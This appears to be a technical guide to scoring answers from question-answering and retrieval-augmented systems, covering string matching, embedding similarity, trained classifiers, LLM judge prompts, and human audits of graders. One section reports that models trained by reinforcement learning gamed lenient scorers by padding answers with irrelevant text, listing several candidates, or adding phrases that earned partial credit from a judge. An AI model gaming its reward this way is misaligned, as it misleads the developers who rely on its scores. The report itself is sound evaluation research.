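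Kamalloo and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models that write whole sentences made the problem much worse. They tested twelve systems on 301 questions sampled at random from the Natural Questions test set. Ten of the systems used a retriever. The other two were closed-book runs of InstructGPT, one with only the question in the prompt (zero-shot) and one that also had 64 example questions with answers (few-shot). The systems gave 1,490 different answers. Two of the researchers, who could use a search engine, judged each answer without knowing where it came from. They disagreed on 202 answers, which a third person settled.

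| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 27.5% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 50.5% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 52.3% | 58.8% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 61.2% | 73.1% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 62.6% | 73.1% |

Across all twelve systems, accuracy rose by 24 points on average, and the ranking changed. Few-shot InstructGPT was eleventh by exact match but first by human judgment, where it took the top place from EMDR². The gap between those two is only 2.7 points, or about eight questions, so another sample might reverse their order. The zero-shot run's rise of 58.8 points is much too large for another sample to reverse. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.23 between the human and exact-match rankings and 0.37 between the human and token F1 rankings.

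Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted and exact match had rejected.

| Why the strings did not match | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Question with many valid answers | 20.6% | The US Postal Service as a government monopoly, missing from the gold list |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960", "July 4, 1960" |
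| Ambiguous question or wrong gold answer | 14% | Largest ethnic group in Mexico: "K'iche", should be "Mestizos" |

A few others gave a number in a different form, such as "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees". Containment would have accepted the answers that put the gold answer inside a longer explanation, which were 10.1% of the total.

Regular expressions did better in the same study. Kamalloo and colleagues tested seven of the systems on 444 questions from the 2002 TREC evaluation, for which the gold answers are patterns. Accuracy as judged by humans averaged 9.9 points above the pattern-matching score, and the ranking of the systems stayed the same except for the two InstructGPT runs. The patterns may not be the only reason for the better result, since the makers of this set had already removed ambiguous and outdated questions.

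Exact match still rejects many correct answers from models much newer than InstructGPT. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared graders on answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B, and found that exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones.

Ho and colleagues compared string scores with human verdicts on 1,288 answers from eight models and found correlations of only 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1. The exact-match correlation is probably too low, because the sample seems to contain unusually few exact matches. None of the sampled answers from Llama 3.1 70B matched exactly, although 61.0% of its answers on Quoref, one of the study's four datasets, did.

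### Extracting the answer from a longer response

A generator may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it answers, so the program has to find the answer in the output. The prompt usually tells the generator where to put the answer. In *Rank4Gen*, the prompt specifies the format "Reasoning: ... Answer: ...", and the program takes the text after the last "Answer:". Taking the last one matters because a generator may give one answer and then change it. In *BOS Summary* (2026), the program also removes anything the generator added after its answer, such as the start of another conversation turn.

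A grading rule that suits one generator may misgrade another's answers. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) asked generators to list possible answers separated by vertical bars, with the most likely first, and graded only the first item. Llama-3.1-8B often used the bar differently. When asked for a drug's dose, for example, it wrote the drug's name, a bar and then the dose, so the program discarded the dose and graded the name. The bar appeared in 77.6% of Llama's answers to the development questions, compared with 17.1% of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's. Llama's score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was 14.0 under this rule and 27.5 when the program graded the whole answer.

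Reasoning models make extraction harder still. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied five extraction rules to the same responses from five such models on multiple-choice questions. Under the strictest rule, Qwen3-8B ranked above the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but under a rule with more patterns, Qwen3-14B came first.

Their remedy is to call the model a second time. The evaluator sends back the question and the full response, switches off the reasoning mode and ends the prompt with "Answer:", so that the model writes only its conclusion. On the factoid questions of TriviaQA, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 35.6% under string matching with pattern extraction and 55.8% with the second call, which moved it from fourth to first among the five models. In a sample of 100 of Qwen3-32B's regenerated answers, string matching accepted 65, and people agreed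 with all of them. The method requires an extra call, and the new answer may differ from the one in the original response.

*ScalableRAG* (2026) uses a separate model to extract the final answer. This model receives the question and the response and must return only the answer, or a fixed phrase if the response has none. Because the extractor could supply the correct answer itself, Pham and Tran never show it the gold answer, and they use the same extractor for every method. It could still answer from parametric memory, so the program should also check that the extracted string appears in the response.

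*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) avoids extraction by calculating F1 on whichever part of a long response best matches the gold answer. This removes the penalty for length, but the gold answer determines which words are scored, so the response "1994, not 1995" would get full marks if the gold answer were 1995.

### How answer length can reverse a ranking

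Even when an answer contains no reasoning to remove, the prompt's instruction about length can change the score a great deal. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, using three answering prompts with the same input text. Average F1 was 18.7%, 36.1% and 52.9%, and the highest score came from the prompt that asked for terse answers. That 34-point difference is larger than most improvements to a retriever could produce.

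Exact match and F1 can penalise correct answers for extra words even when generators are told to answer briefly. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked four generators for the shortest correct answer and varied the number of passages from one to five. When the added passages came from different kinds of document, an LLM judge accepted a larger share of answers, rising from 72.6% to 87.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, for example. Exact match and F1 drifted down because the answers grew longer with more passages. An evaluator using only those two scores would have concluded that the extra passages did harm. Token recall, which ignores surplus words, closely tracked the judge's scores.

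Exact match is safer when the systems write in the same style. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared five methods with one generator. An LLM judge scored each method 8.6 to 9.7 points higher than exact match did, so their order did not change. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found similar losses of accuracy in multi-turn conversations under F1 and an LLM judge across many configurations, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.96.

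String matching lowers some generators' scores more than others'. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, F1 and an LLM judge ranked the conditions in the same order, but F1 understated the gap between giving the model the full documents and using retrieval because it penalised Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for adding explanations to yes/no answers. In *AB-RAG* (2026), exact match rejected correct answers from a closed model that had added details such as a state name. That paper treats F1 as the fairer way to compare generators, but the LoCoMo scores show that F1 also depends heavily on answer length.

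An evaluator comparing generators should therefore give them all the same instruction and compare the lengths of their answers, as Pham and Tran recommend. If one system's answers are much longer, its string score is not comparable with the others'. Also, if the finished product will give users full sentences, a run with one-word answers tests a slightly different system.

### When string matching is enough

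String matching works well when answers come in a small set of forms, such as years, product codes, or yes and no. For the lighthouse question, the program can extract every four-digit year from the answer and accept the answer only if it finds 1887 and no other year. This rule accepts "in the spring of 1887" and rejects "either 1887 or 1902". The rule works only when the question asks for just a year and the answer mentions no other years.

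Developers also use string rules to train models. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers and training adjusts the model to score higher, so the rule must be quick to compute and hard to exploit. *Search-R1* (2025) rewards exact match on the extracted answer, in part because this takes less computation than a neural reward model. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) adopted exact string matching after an agent learned to pad its reasoning with plausible phrases that earned partial credit from an LLM judge.

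Models can easily exploit scoring rules that ignore surplus words. In *MaskSearch* (2025), a model trained on token recall filled its answers with irrelevant text. When the developers added a length penalty, it listed several candidate answers instead. An LLM judge worked much better as a reward. *ZeroSearch* (2025) attributes very long answers to exact match and uses F1 instead, as does *R1-Searcher* (2025). Strict exact match gives long answers no credit, though, so the rule that caused the problem in *ZeroSearch* was presumably containment.

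Pham and Tran found the same problem in a component that chose between candidate answers. They trained it with a containment rule, and it learned to prefer long answers that named several people or places. Under a strict rule, their system's score fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the scores of the systems they compared it with changed by only a few points.

F1 has a milder bias towards length. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), answers averaged 2.85 in length under an F1 reward and 2.42 under exact match, and the model trained on exact match scored higher on both measures. Such a model has also learned to write in the style of the gold answers, which may explain part of its lead over an untrained model when answers are scored by string matching.

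String matching also works well for regression tests. A developer who changes the chunk size or the prompt wants to know within minutes whether any answers got worse, and a string rule always scores an unchanged answer the same way. It is also reliable when it accepts an answer. Among the 171,228 answers that Ross and colleagues scored, the LLM judge rejected none of the exact matches. That result was likely, because the judge had instructions to accept any answer containing the gold answer.

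The rejections are less reliable, since the judge accepted 32.0% of the answers without an exact match. A cheap solution is to send only the rejected answers to a more expensive grader. Ho and colleagues did this with an LLM judge and got almost the same scores as when the judge graded every answer.

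## Scoring answers by meaning

Three kinds of grader can accept "Environmental Protection Agency" when the gold answer is "EPA": LLM judges, embedding similarity (how close two texts lie in a vector space), and small classifiers trained on answers that people have graded. In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) timed graders of each kind on 10,000 answers.

| Grader | What it receives | What it returns | Time for 10,000 answers |
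|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, for comparison | Gold answer, system's answer | 0 or 1 | 3 seconds |
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore) | Gold answer, system's answer | A number, which the evaluator compares with a threshold | 5 minutes on one GPU |
| Trained classifier (PEDANTS) | Question, gold answer, system's answer | Correct or incorrect | 1 minute without a GPU |
| LLM judge (GPT-4) | Question, gold answer, system's answer, written rules | A label such as "correct" | 140 minutes and about $120 |

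### Embedding similarity with a threshold

*Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022) compares three ways of measuring similarity. A bi-encoder turns each answer into one vector, as a retriever does with passages, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. BERTScore keeps a vector for every token, pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text, and combines those similarities into one score. A cross-encoder processes both answers together and outputs a score, which is slower but usually more accurate.

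All three methods return a score, so the evaluator has to choose a threshold. For the gold answer "National Football League" and the reply "the NFL", the bi-encoder gave 0.50, BERTScore 0.43 and the cross-encoder 0.90. With a threshold of 0.6, the reply would pass only under the cross-encoder.

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus then compared the scores with human labels on 3,559 answer pairs from Natural Questions. When the two answers shared at least one word, the cross-encoder's rank correlation with the labels was 0.65, compared with 0.41 for token F1. When they shared no words, the cases string rules handle worst, the cross-encoder's correlation was only 0.20. Names were the main difficulty, so they trained a new bi-encoder on about 40,000 pairs of names, but this raised the bi-encoder's correlation on answer pairs without shared words only from 0.21 to 0.25. The cross-encoder's score could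 also depend on the order of the answers. It gave "11" and "eleven" 0.09 in one order and 0.89 in the other.

Similarity is a poor test of correctness because a wrong answer to a factoid question is usually the same kind of thing as the right one, such as another year or another surname. Words of the same kind occur in similar sentences, so embedding models place them close together. Li and colleagues found that BERTScore and a trained neural grader both accepted "queen" for "king" and "right" for "left".

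Numbers are especially difficult for embedding models. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 models on retrieving texts by their numerical details and found an average accuracy of 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. The models did best on decimals, at 0.62, and no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers, the form most years take. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), the similarity between two numbers followed their shared digits more closely than their values in 19 of 24 models. Such a model may place 1887 closer to 1987 than to 1890. If the gold answer is 1887, both other years are wrong, so even a model that measured numerical distance perfectly would not solve the problem.

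Negation barely changes embedding similarity scores. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 between "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" under three embedding models. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence produced a similarity of 0.96 with the original, and negating one of the sentences produced 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which depends mainly on topic.

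In 2026, Mehta, Ojo and Curry tested many metrics on the same altered answers in *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*. They had a small language model rewrite answers from four datasets in eight ways, such as paraphrasing them, changing a number or adding a negation, and selected 500 results by hand. For each metric they calculated the AUC, the chance that it scores a random rewrite with the same meaning above a random rewrite with a different one. Guessing would give 0.5. On changed numbers, embedding similarity and token F1 both scored 0.111, so they usually gave the answer with the wrong number a higher score. On negations, two versions of BERTScore scored 0.297 and 0.381, while an LLM judge scored 0.695. The individual figures are rough because the 500 examples are spread over eight kinds of change, but both weaknesses are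 consistent with the other tests.

Embedding similarity is more useful for comparing the topics of texts. Haas and colleagues used it, with a cutoff of 0.77, to find near-duplicate questions in SimpleQA.

### Classifiers trained on graded answers

A classifier can learn which differences matter from examples that people have graded. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, built one called BERT matching, or BEM. Under their definition, an answer can replace the gold answer if it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessive. Swapping the two answers can change the result. For a question about which acquired condition weakens the immune system, raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" when the gold answer was "HIV/AIDS". If the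 longer answer were the gold one, the shorter one would leave out relevant information.

Raters applied this definition to pairs of gold and system answers from SQuAD that did not match exactly, and judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. Bulian and colleagues then trained BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, on 9,090 of the graded pairs to create BEM. BEM takes the question, the gold answer and the system's answer, and returns a score. The system's answer counts as correct if the score is above 0.5.

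BEM's input includes the question because the question can affect whether one answer is as good as another. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which teachers are retiring, but not if it asks who is retiring. Adding the question raised BEM's agreement with human raters from 89.3% to 90.7% on answers from one system.

How well BEM works on other datasets depends on their questions. In *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), a set of questions about images, it agreed with a human expert on 96% of answers. But Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) found in *CFMatch* that it disagreed with people on 702 of 1,688 answers from ROPES, a dataset about cause and effect. It accepted "less" for "more" and "Thursday" for "Wednesday". Many ROPES questions offer two options, so a wrong answer is often the opposite of the right one, and the SQuAD pairs probably contained few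 such cases. Bulian and colleagues also warn that BEM generally accepts an answer with more detail than the gold answer, even if the evidence doesn't support the detail. It might accept "4 March 1887" for the lighthouse when the harbour report gives only the month.

Li and colleagues designed CFMatch as a much smaller alternative to BEM, taking up less than 1 MB. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The features are the words of the question and both answers, weighted by how distinctive each word is, together with token precision, recall and F1. This lets the classifier learn how much word overlap to require instead of relying on a fixed F1 threshold. Li and colleagues trained it on the SQuAD pairs, their graded ROPES answers and 3,989 examples that GPT-4 wrote to illustrate rules from quiz competitions.

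The choice of classifier and training data can change a system's score enormously. Li and colleagues graded the answers that Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model, gave to Natural Questions without any passages:

| Grader | Trained on SQuAD pairs only | Trained on the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| CFMatch | 11.2% | 51.6% |
| BERT classifier | 82.8% | 69.4% |

The trained classifier accepted 82.8% of Llama 2's answers, while exact match accepted 4.4%. On a sample from the same dataset, people judged 71.4% of answers from InstructGPT, a far larger model, to be correct, so the classifier probably accepted many wrong answers from Llama 2. Evaluators who use a trained classifier on a new dataset should also grade a sample of the answers by hand.

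PEDANTS, the successor to CFMatch, first predicts the type of question, such as who, when or where, and which of seven quiz rules applies. For example, one rule accepts well-known aliases, and another requires exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation. A logistic regression then grades the answer using these predictions, the word features and the overlap scores.

Li and colleagues illustrate PEDANTS with two pairs of answers, each with a token F1 of 0.5. In the first pair, on who was US president in 2023, the gold answer is "Joe Biden" and the reply is "Joseph Biden", which PEDANTS accepts under its alias rule. In the second, on when he became president, the gold answer is "Jan 20, 2021" and the reply is "2021", which PEDANTS rejects under its rule for dates.

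PEDANTS is limited to the words in its training data, so it can fail to match near-synonyms such as "cold" and "chilly". It suits tasks that need many answers scored quickly, such as training a model. For a final evaluation with a few thousand answers, an LLM judge is usually affordable, and it can apply new rules without training.

### Building the judge's prompt

The judge's prompt needs at least the question, the gold answers, the system's answer and an instruction to return a label. Without the gold answers, the judge has to rely on its own memory, and Feng and colleagues note that such judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. The prompt should include the whole gold list, because a judge that sees only one accepted answer may reject another.

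This simple design already agrees with people better than string rules do. Ho and colleagues found that every LLM judge they tested had a correlation of at least 0.653 with human verdicts, while token F1 reached 0.451 with its best threshold. The rest of the prompt gives rules for answers that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The prompt that Wei and colleagues published with SimpleQA, now a common starting point, defines three labels, "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", and gives examples of each.

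**Extra detail.** An answer is correct if it contains the gold answer and nothing that contradicts it. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and so is a reply that adds the minutes in which he scored. In their revision, Haas and colleagues tell the judge to consider only the direct answer, so a reply that gives 1887 for the lighthouse and invents a name for the keeper would count as correct. If users will read such details, the evaluator needs a separate check on them.

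**Hedging.** Expressions of doubt do not affect the grade. A reply with the right names is correct even with a caveat that they need double-checking, and a wrong name is incorrect even after "I think".

**Partial answers.** If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" alone is incorrect, but a reply that gives Malia and admits to not knowing the other name is "not attempted". The judge must also ignore parts of the gold answer that the question doesn't ask for, so "San Francisco" correctly answers a question about a city even if the gold answer is "San Francisco, California".

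**Numerical precision.** In SimpleQA's prompt, a number must be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. If the gold answer is 120k, then 115k and 124k are correct and 113k is incorrect. But another example in the same prompt breaks this rule by accepting a height of 1.75 metres when the gold answer is 1.73. Haas and colleagues replaced the rule with their acceptable ranges and changed the example to 1.74, with a range of 1.72 to 1.74.

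Under the original prompt, a reply that lists the right answer among wrong ones is incorrect. Under the revised prompt, the judge grades the reply's final choice, or labels the reply "not attempted" if it never settles on one answer. "Either 1887 or 1902" is therefore incorrect under the original prompt and "not attempted" under the revised one. It earns no credit either way, but the label affects the score when the evaluator penalises wrong answers more heavily than abstentions.

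Under SimpleQA's grading prompt, typos in people's names don't count as errors if the person is clearly the same. An evaluator should drop this rule for a staff directory or parish register, where two people's names may differ by one letter.

For the lighthouse question, a short prompt with these rules could look like this:

```
Compare the system's answer with the gold answers. Return one label:
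CORRECT, INCORRECT or NOT_ATTEMPTED.

- Treat the gold answers as true, even if you remember something else.
- Accept any wording that means the same as one of the gold answers.
- Ignore extra detail unless it contradicts the gold answers.
- Ignore expressions of doubt. Grade the answer the response settles on.
- If the response offers several answers and settles on none,
  return NOT_ATTEMPTED.
- If the question asks for several items, require all of them.
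- Do not require detail that the question does not ask for.
- Accept a number only if it equals the gold number or is in its range.

Question: In what year did keepers first light the lamp of the
Port Ellery lighthouse?
Gold answers: 1887; March 1887
System's answer: Keepers lit it in the spring of 1887.
```

The judge should return CORRECT. The full SimpleQA prompt also contains more than a dozen graded examples, which help because "contradicts" and "settles on" can be interpreted in different ways.

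### Finding the cases that the rules leave open

Haas and colleagues developed a way to find gaps in a judge's rules without reading thousands of verdicts. It relies on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word. At temperature 0, a judge nearly always returns the same verdict on the same answer. At a high temperature, it often picks less likely labels too, so its verdicts on the same answer vary when no label is clearly the most likely.

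1. Collect responses to the questions from several different models.
2. Have the judge grade each response ten times at temperature 2.0.
3. Sort the responses by how much the ten verdicts disagree.
4. Read the responses with the most disagreement, and add a rule to the prompt or correct the gold answer.

The responses with the most disagreement fell into four groups. Some gave the right answer and then added information or corrected the question, like the reply about the governor of Assam. Others gave an approximate number. When the gold answer was that an astronomer could classify 200 stars an hour, one model calculated 180 from a rate of three a minute. A third group claimed that the information did not exist or was hard to find. The rest avoided a direct answer, for example by saying that a television series never states how long a character had worked in his department.

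In the last two groups, it was unclear whether the model had attempted an answer, so Haas and colleagues added examples of such replies to the prompt. Their changes lengthened it from 963 to 1,124 words. The same test works on a private question set, where it may reveal other gaps, such as the lack of a rule on whether a form number needs its version suffix.

The method finds only verdicts that vary, so if the judge makes the same mistake all ten times, the response goes to the bottom of the list and nobody reads it.

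### When the judge overrides the gold answer

A judge can make such a consistent mistake when the gold answer conflicts with its parametric memory. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026) with 13 judges and questions from four datasets. They replaced each gold answer with a different one and had GPT-4o write two one-sentence replies, one matching the original gold answer and one matching the new one. People checked every item. Each judge received SimpleQA's prompt with one of the two gold answers, and had to accept the reply that matched it and reject the other.

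A random swap replaced the gold answer with one of the same type, such as a person or a number, from another question in the dataset. One swap changed the gold answer for the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as one famous goalkeeper in place of another.

The table shows the results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of school science questions. Its last two columns break down the accuracy on swapped gold answers by the two kinds of reply.

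| Judge | Accuracy, original gold answer | Accuracy, swapped gold answer | Matching replies accepted | Non-matching replies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3 4B with reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell to chance because it rejected 86% of the replies that matched the gold answer in its prompt. The small Qwen model, which reasons before it answers, accepted matching replies but also accepted 76% of the replies that were true in the real world but contradicted the gold answer. GPT-5 made few errors of either kind. Reasoning raised the larger Qwen3 30B's accuracy on the same test from 49.3% to 85.2%.

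Several other results suggest that parametric memory causes the loss of accuracy. The loss almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues chose a new gold answer that agreed with the judge's own wrong answer to the question. Accuracy fell more when the new answer was a famous person's name than when it was an obscure person's. It also fell more on questions about stable facts than on questions about fast-changing ones, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. Larger models were not reliably better.

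A judge might reasonably treat an absurd gold answer from the random swaps, such as 126 campuses, as a mistake. But GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ still fell from 99.1% to 77.1% with the plausible swaps. Even when the gold answer is wrong, a judge that silently replaces it does not help the evaluator, because the score then partly measures agreement with the judge's memory and the faulty gold answer stays in the dataset.

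The risk depends on the kind of fact. Facts found only in a private archive are probably the safest, because the judge has no competing answer. Updated facts are riskier, especially when they had been stable for decades. If a company moves its head office, for example, the judge may reject the new location and accept the old one. Invented facts are the riskiest. Some datasets replace real names with false ones to check whether a generator uses its passages, which creates the same problem for the judge as the swapped gold answers did.

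Lee and colleagues tried to correct GPT-4o's behavior with better prompts. The table shows how many points GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell when they swapped the gold answers.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA's prompt | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to rely only on the gold answer | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Graded examples with swapped gold answers | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
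| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The explicit instruction, which resembles the first rule in the lighthouse prompt, helped somewhat and is worth keeping. Reasoning reduced the losses on plausible swaps but increased them on random ones. Lee and colleagues read the reasoning in 50 of the cases it made worse, and in all 50 GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge instead of the gold answer. In one item, they changed the name of Mowgli's enemy in *The Jungle Book* to Bing Russell, and GPT-4o wrote that the correct answer should be Shere Khan and rejected the matching reply.

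Changing the judge worked much better than changing the prompt. Models newer than GPT-5 may resist the problem at least as well, but evaluators often choose a small, cheap judge, and several small ones did badly here. An evaluator can test a judge on about 50 of their own questions by swapping the gold answers and writing a matching and a non-matching reply for each. Running exact match first also helps, because it accepts replies identical to a gold answer before the judge can reject them. Classifiers such as PEDANTS have very little world knowledge, so they should be less prone to this error, though Lee and colleagues did not test them.

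### Whether the judge should see the retrieved passages

A judge that decides whether an answer is correct should usually not be given the retrieved passages. If the tourist leaflet gives 1886 for the lighthouse and the retriever returns it, a judge with the leaflet in its prompt may accept 1886. Two systems could also get different grades for the same answer because their retrievers returned different passages.

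Even the right passage may not help a metric judge answers. When Bulian and colleagues added the SQuAD passage containing the answer to BEM's usual input of the question, reference answer and candidate answer, its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.5%. They estimated that only 2% to 3% of their examples needed the passage. In the rest, it added a lot of irrelevant text.

A few answers make sense only with their source. One SQuAD question asks who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world. The gold answer is "women", but a system answered "Queen Bees", which was Tesla's metaphor for them. For such questions, the evaluator can put the gold passage in the judge's prompt, so that every system's answer is graded against the same evidence. This may also help when the list of gold answers is incomplete, since Feng and colleagues point out that a judge given only the reference answers is limited by any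 gaps in them.

Some evaluation tools give an LLM the retrieved passages and ask it whether they support the answer. In the test by Mehta and colleagues, this measure, often called faithfulness, had the best AUC on changed numbers (0.854), perhaps because the judge could look for the original number in the passage. Its AUC on negations was only 0.542. A system that copies a wrong year from the leaflet is faithful to its passages but gives a wrong answer, so the evaluator should record faithfulness separately from correctness.

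### What a panel of judges can repair

An evaluator can also take the majority verdict of several judges. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time. With nine such judges, the figure would be 99.9%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language-model judges was worth only about 2.2 independent votes, because the judges tended to be wrong about the same items. The panel did little or no better than its best single member, and sometimes did worse. Weighting the votes could not correct for these shared errors.

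The results of Lee and colleagues show that a panel of judges from different companies can still reject most correct answers. On SciQ with random swaps, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 25.6% of the replies that matched the gold answer, Qwen2.5 32B accepted 23.3% and GPT-4o accepted 14.0%. A majority vote requires two of the three judges to accept the same reply, so this panel could accept at most 31.5% of the matching replies, however the judges' errors overlapped.

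Panels did help in *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), which compared LLM judges with people on three datasets. Agreement between single judges and the human majority ranged from about 0.7 to 0.93 on Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), depending on the judge and the system it graded. The judges' majority vote usually agreed with people better than single judges did. This is consistent with the result for nine judges, because a panel can beat its typical member without beating its best one. A panel is therefore useful when the evaluator doesn't know which judge is best, though a small sample of human verdicts can often identify the best judge for less than it costs to run every judge on every answer.

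Disagreement within a panel is also an easy way to find answers that a person should read. A person should check some unanimous verdicts too, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also found that these were far less reliable than they appeared.

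## Checking the grader and stating the error margin

To find out how often a grader errs, the evaluator has people label a sample of the answers the grader scored. The error rates help the evaluator choose a grader, correct an accuracy score and state how far that score could be from the true accuracy.

### Labelling a sample of the graded answers

1. Grade the answers of every system in the comparison.
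2. For each system, draw one random sample of the answers that the grader accepted and another of those it rejected.
3. Remove the system names and verdicts, and shuffle the answers.
4. Have two people independently label each answer as correct, wrong, an abstention or impossible to decide, and note the evidence.
5. Have a third person settle the disagreements, still without seeing the grader's verdicts.
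6. Count the false rejections and false acceptances separately for each system.

Human annotators should also label any answers that an LLM judge declined to grade. In an audit by Feng and colleagues, 79% to 89% of such answers were correct, so counting them as wrong would add many false rejections.

The rejected answers need a sample of their own because there are usually fewer of them and they contain all the false rejections. But the evaluator then has to weight the counts. Suppose that a judge grades 1,000 answers and people label 225 of them:

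| Judge's verdict | Answers | Labelled by people | Correct | Wrong | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 720 | 125 | 123 | 2 | 720/125 = 5.76 |
| Rejected | 280 | 100 | 22 | 78 | 280/100 = 2.80 |

Multiplying by the weights gives about 708 correct answers that the judge accepted and 62 that it rejected. The judge's sensitivity (se), the share of correct answers it accepts, is 708/770, or 92%. By the same method, its specificity (sp), the share of wrong answers it rejects, is 218/230, or 95%. Without the weights, the figures would be 85% and 97.5%.

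The specificity here depends heavily on the two wrong answers that people found among the accepted ones. If they had found four, specificity would be 90%. Good systems produce few wrong answers, so specificity is often the less certain figure. An evaluator can also test the grader on deliberately wrong answers. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite long gold answers with more and more factual errors, then checked whether each grader's scores fell as the errors increased. For the lighthouse question, the evaluator could submit 1886, 1878 and 1987. These results belong in a separate count, since invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the generator's own.

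A single error rate is not enough, because two graders with similar rates can bias scores in opposite directions. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,543 questions about long chat histories, uses different LLM judges for its Russian and English versions. A linguist reviewed the verdicts that differed from human labels. Counting only errors that changed the final grade, the Russian judge made 37 false rejections and 21 false acceptances, while the English judge made 11 false rejections and 36 false acceptances. On these counts, the Russian score was about 1 point too low and the English score about 1.6 points too high, so judge errors raised the English score by about 2.7 points relative to the Russian score.

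Short answers are fairly quick to label. The two people who labelled 400 answers for Feng and colleagues reported spending 670 and 415 minutes, or between one and two minutes per answer.

### Why agreement does not prove correctness

If most answers are correct, two people will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own number of "correct" labels but assigned them at random. *SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared the majority vote of five LLM judges with human labels on 200 answers to questions about scientific papers. The vote matched the human labels on 184 answers (92%), and kappa was 0.802, which implies a p_e of about 60%. If both sides had marked 95% of the answers correct, p_e would have been 90.5%, and the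 same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.16. A low kappa can therefore mean that the sample has too few wrong answers to test either side's judgment.

Kappa also treats both kinds of disagreement alike, so it cannot replace the separate counts of false rejections and false acceptances.

Evaluators sometimes report agreement among LLM judges as evidence that the judges grade well. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) does this for three judges from different companies, which graded 610,500 answers. Pairs of judges agreed on 91.8% of the answers on average, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.83. Agreement this high shows that the verdicts are not random, but the judges could still be making the same mistakes.

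*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how often judges make the same mistake on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of similar accuracy.

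The estimate that these nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes comes from the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ, here 0.391, is the average correlation between their errors. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors cannot raise the figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

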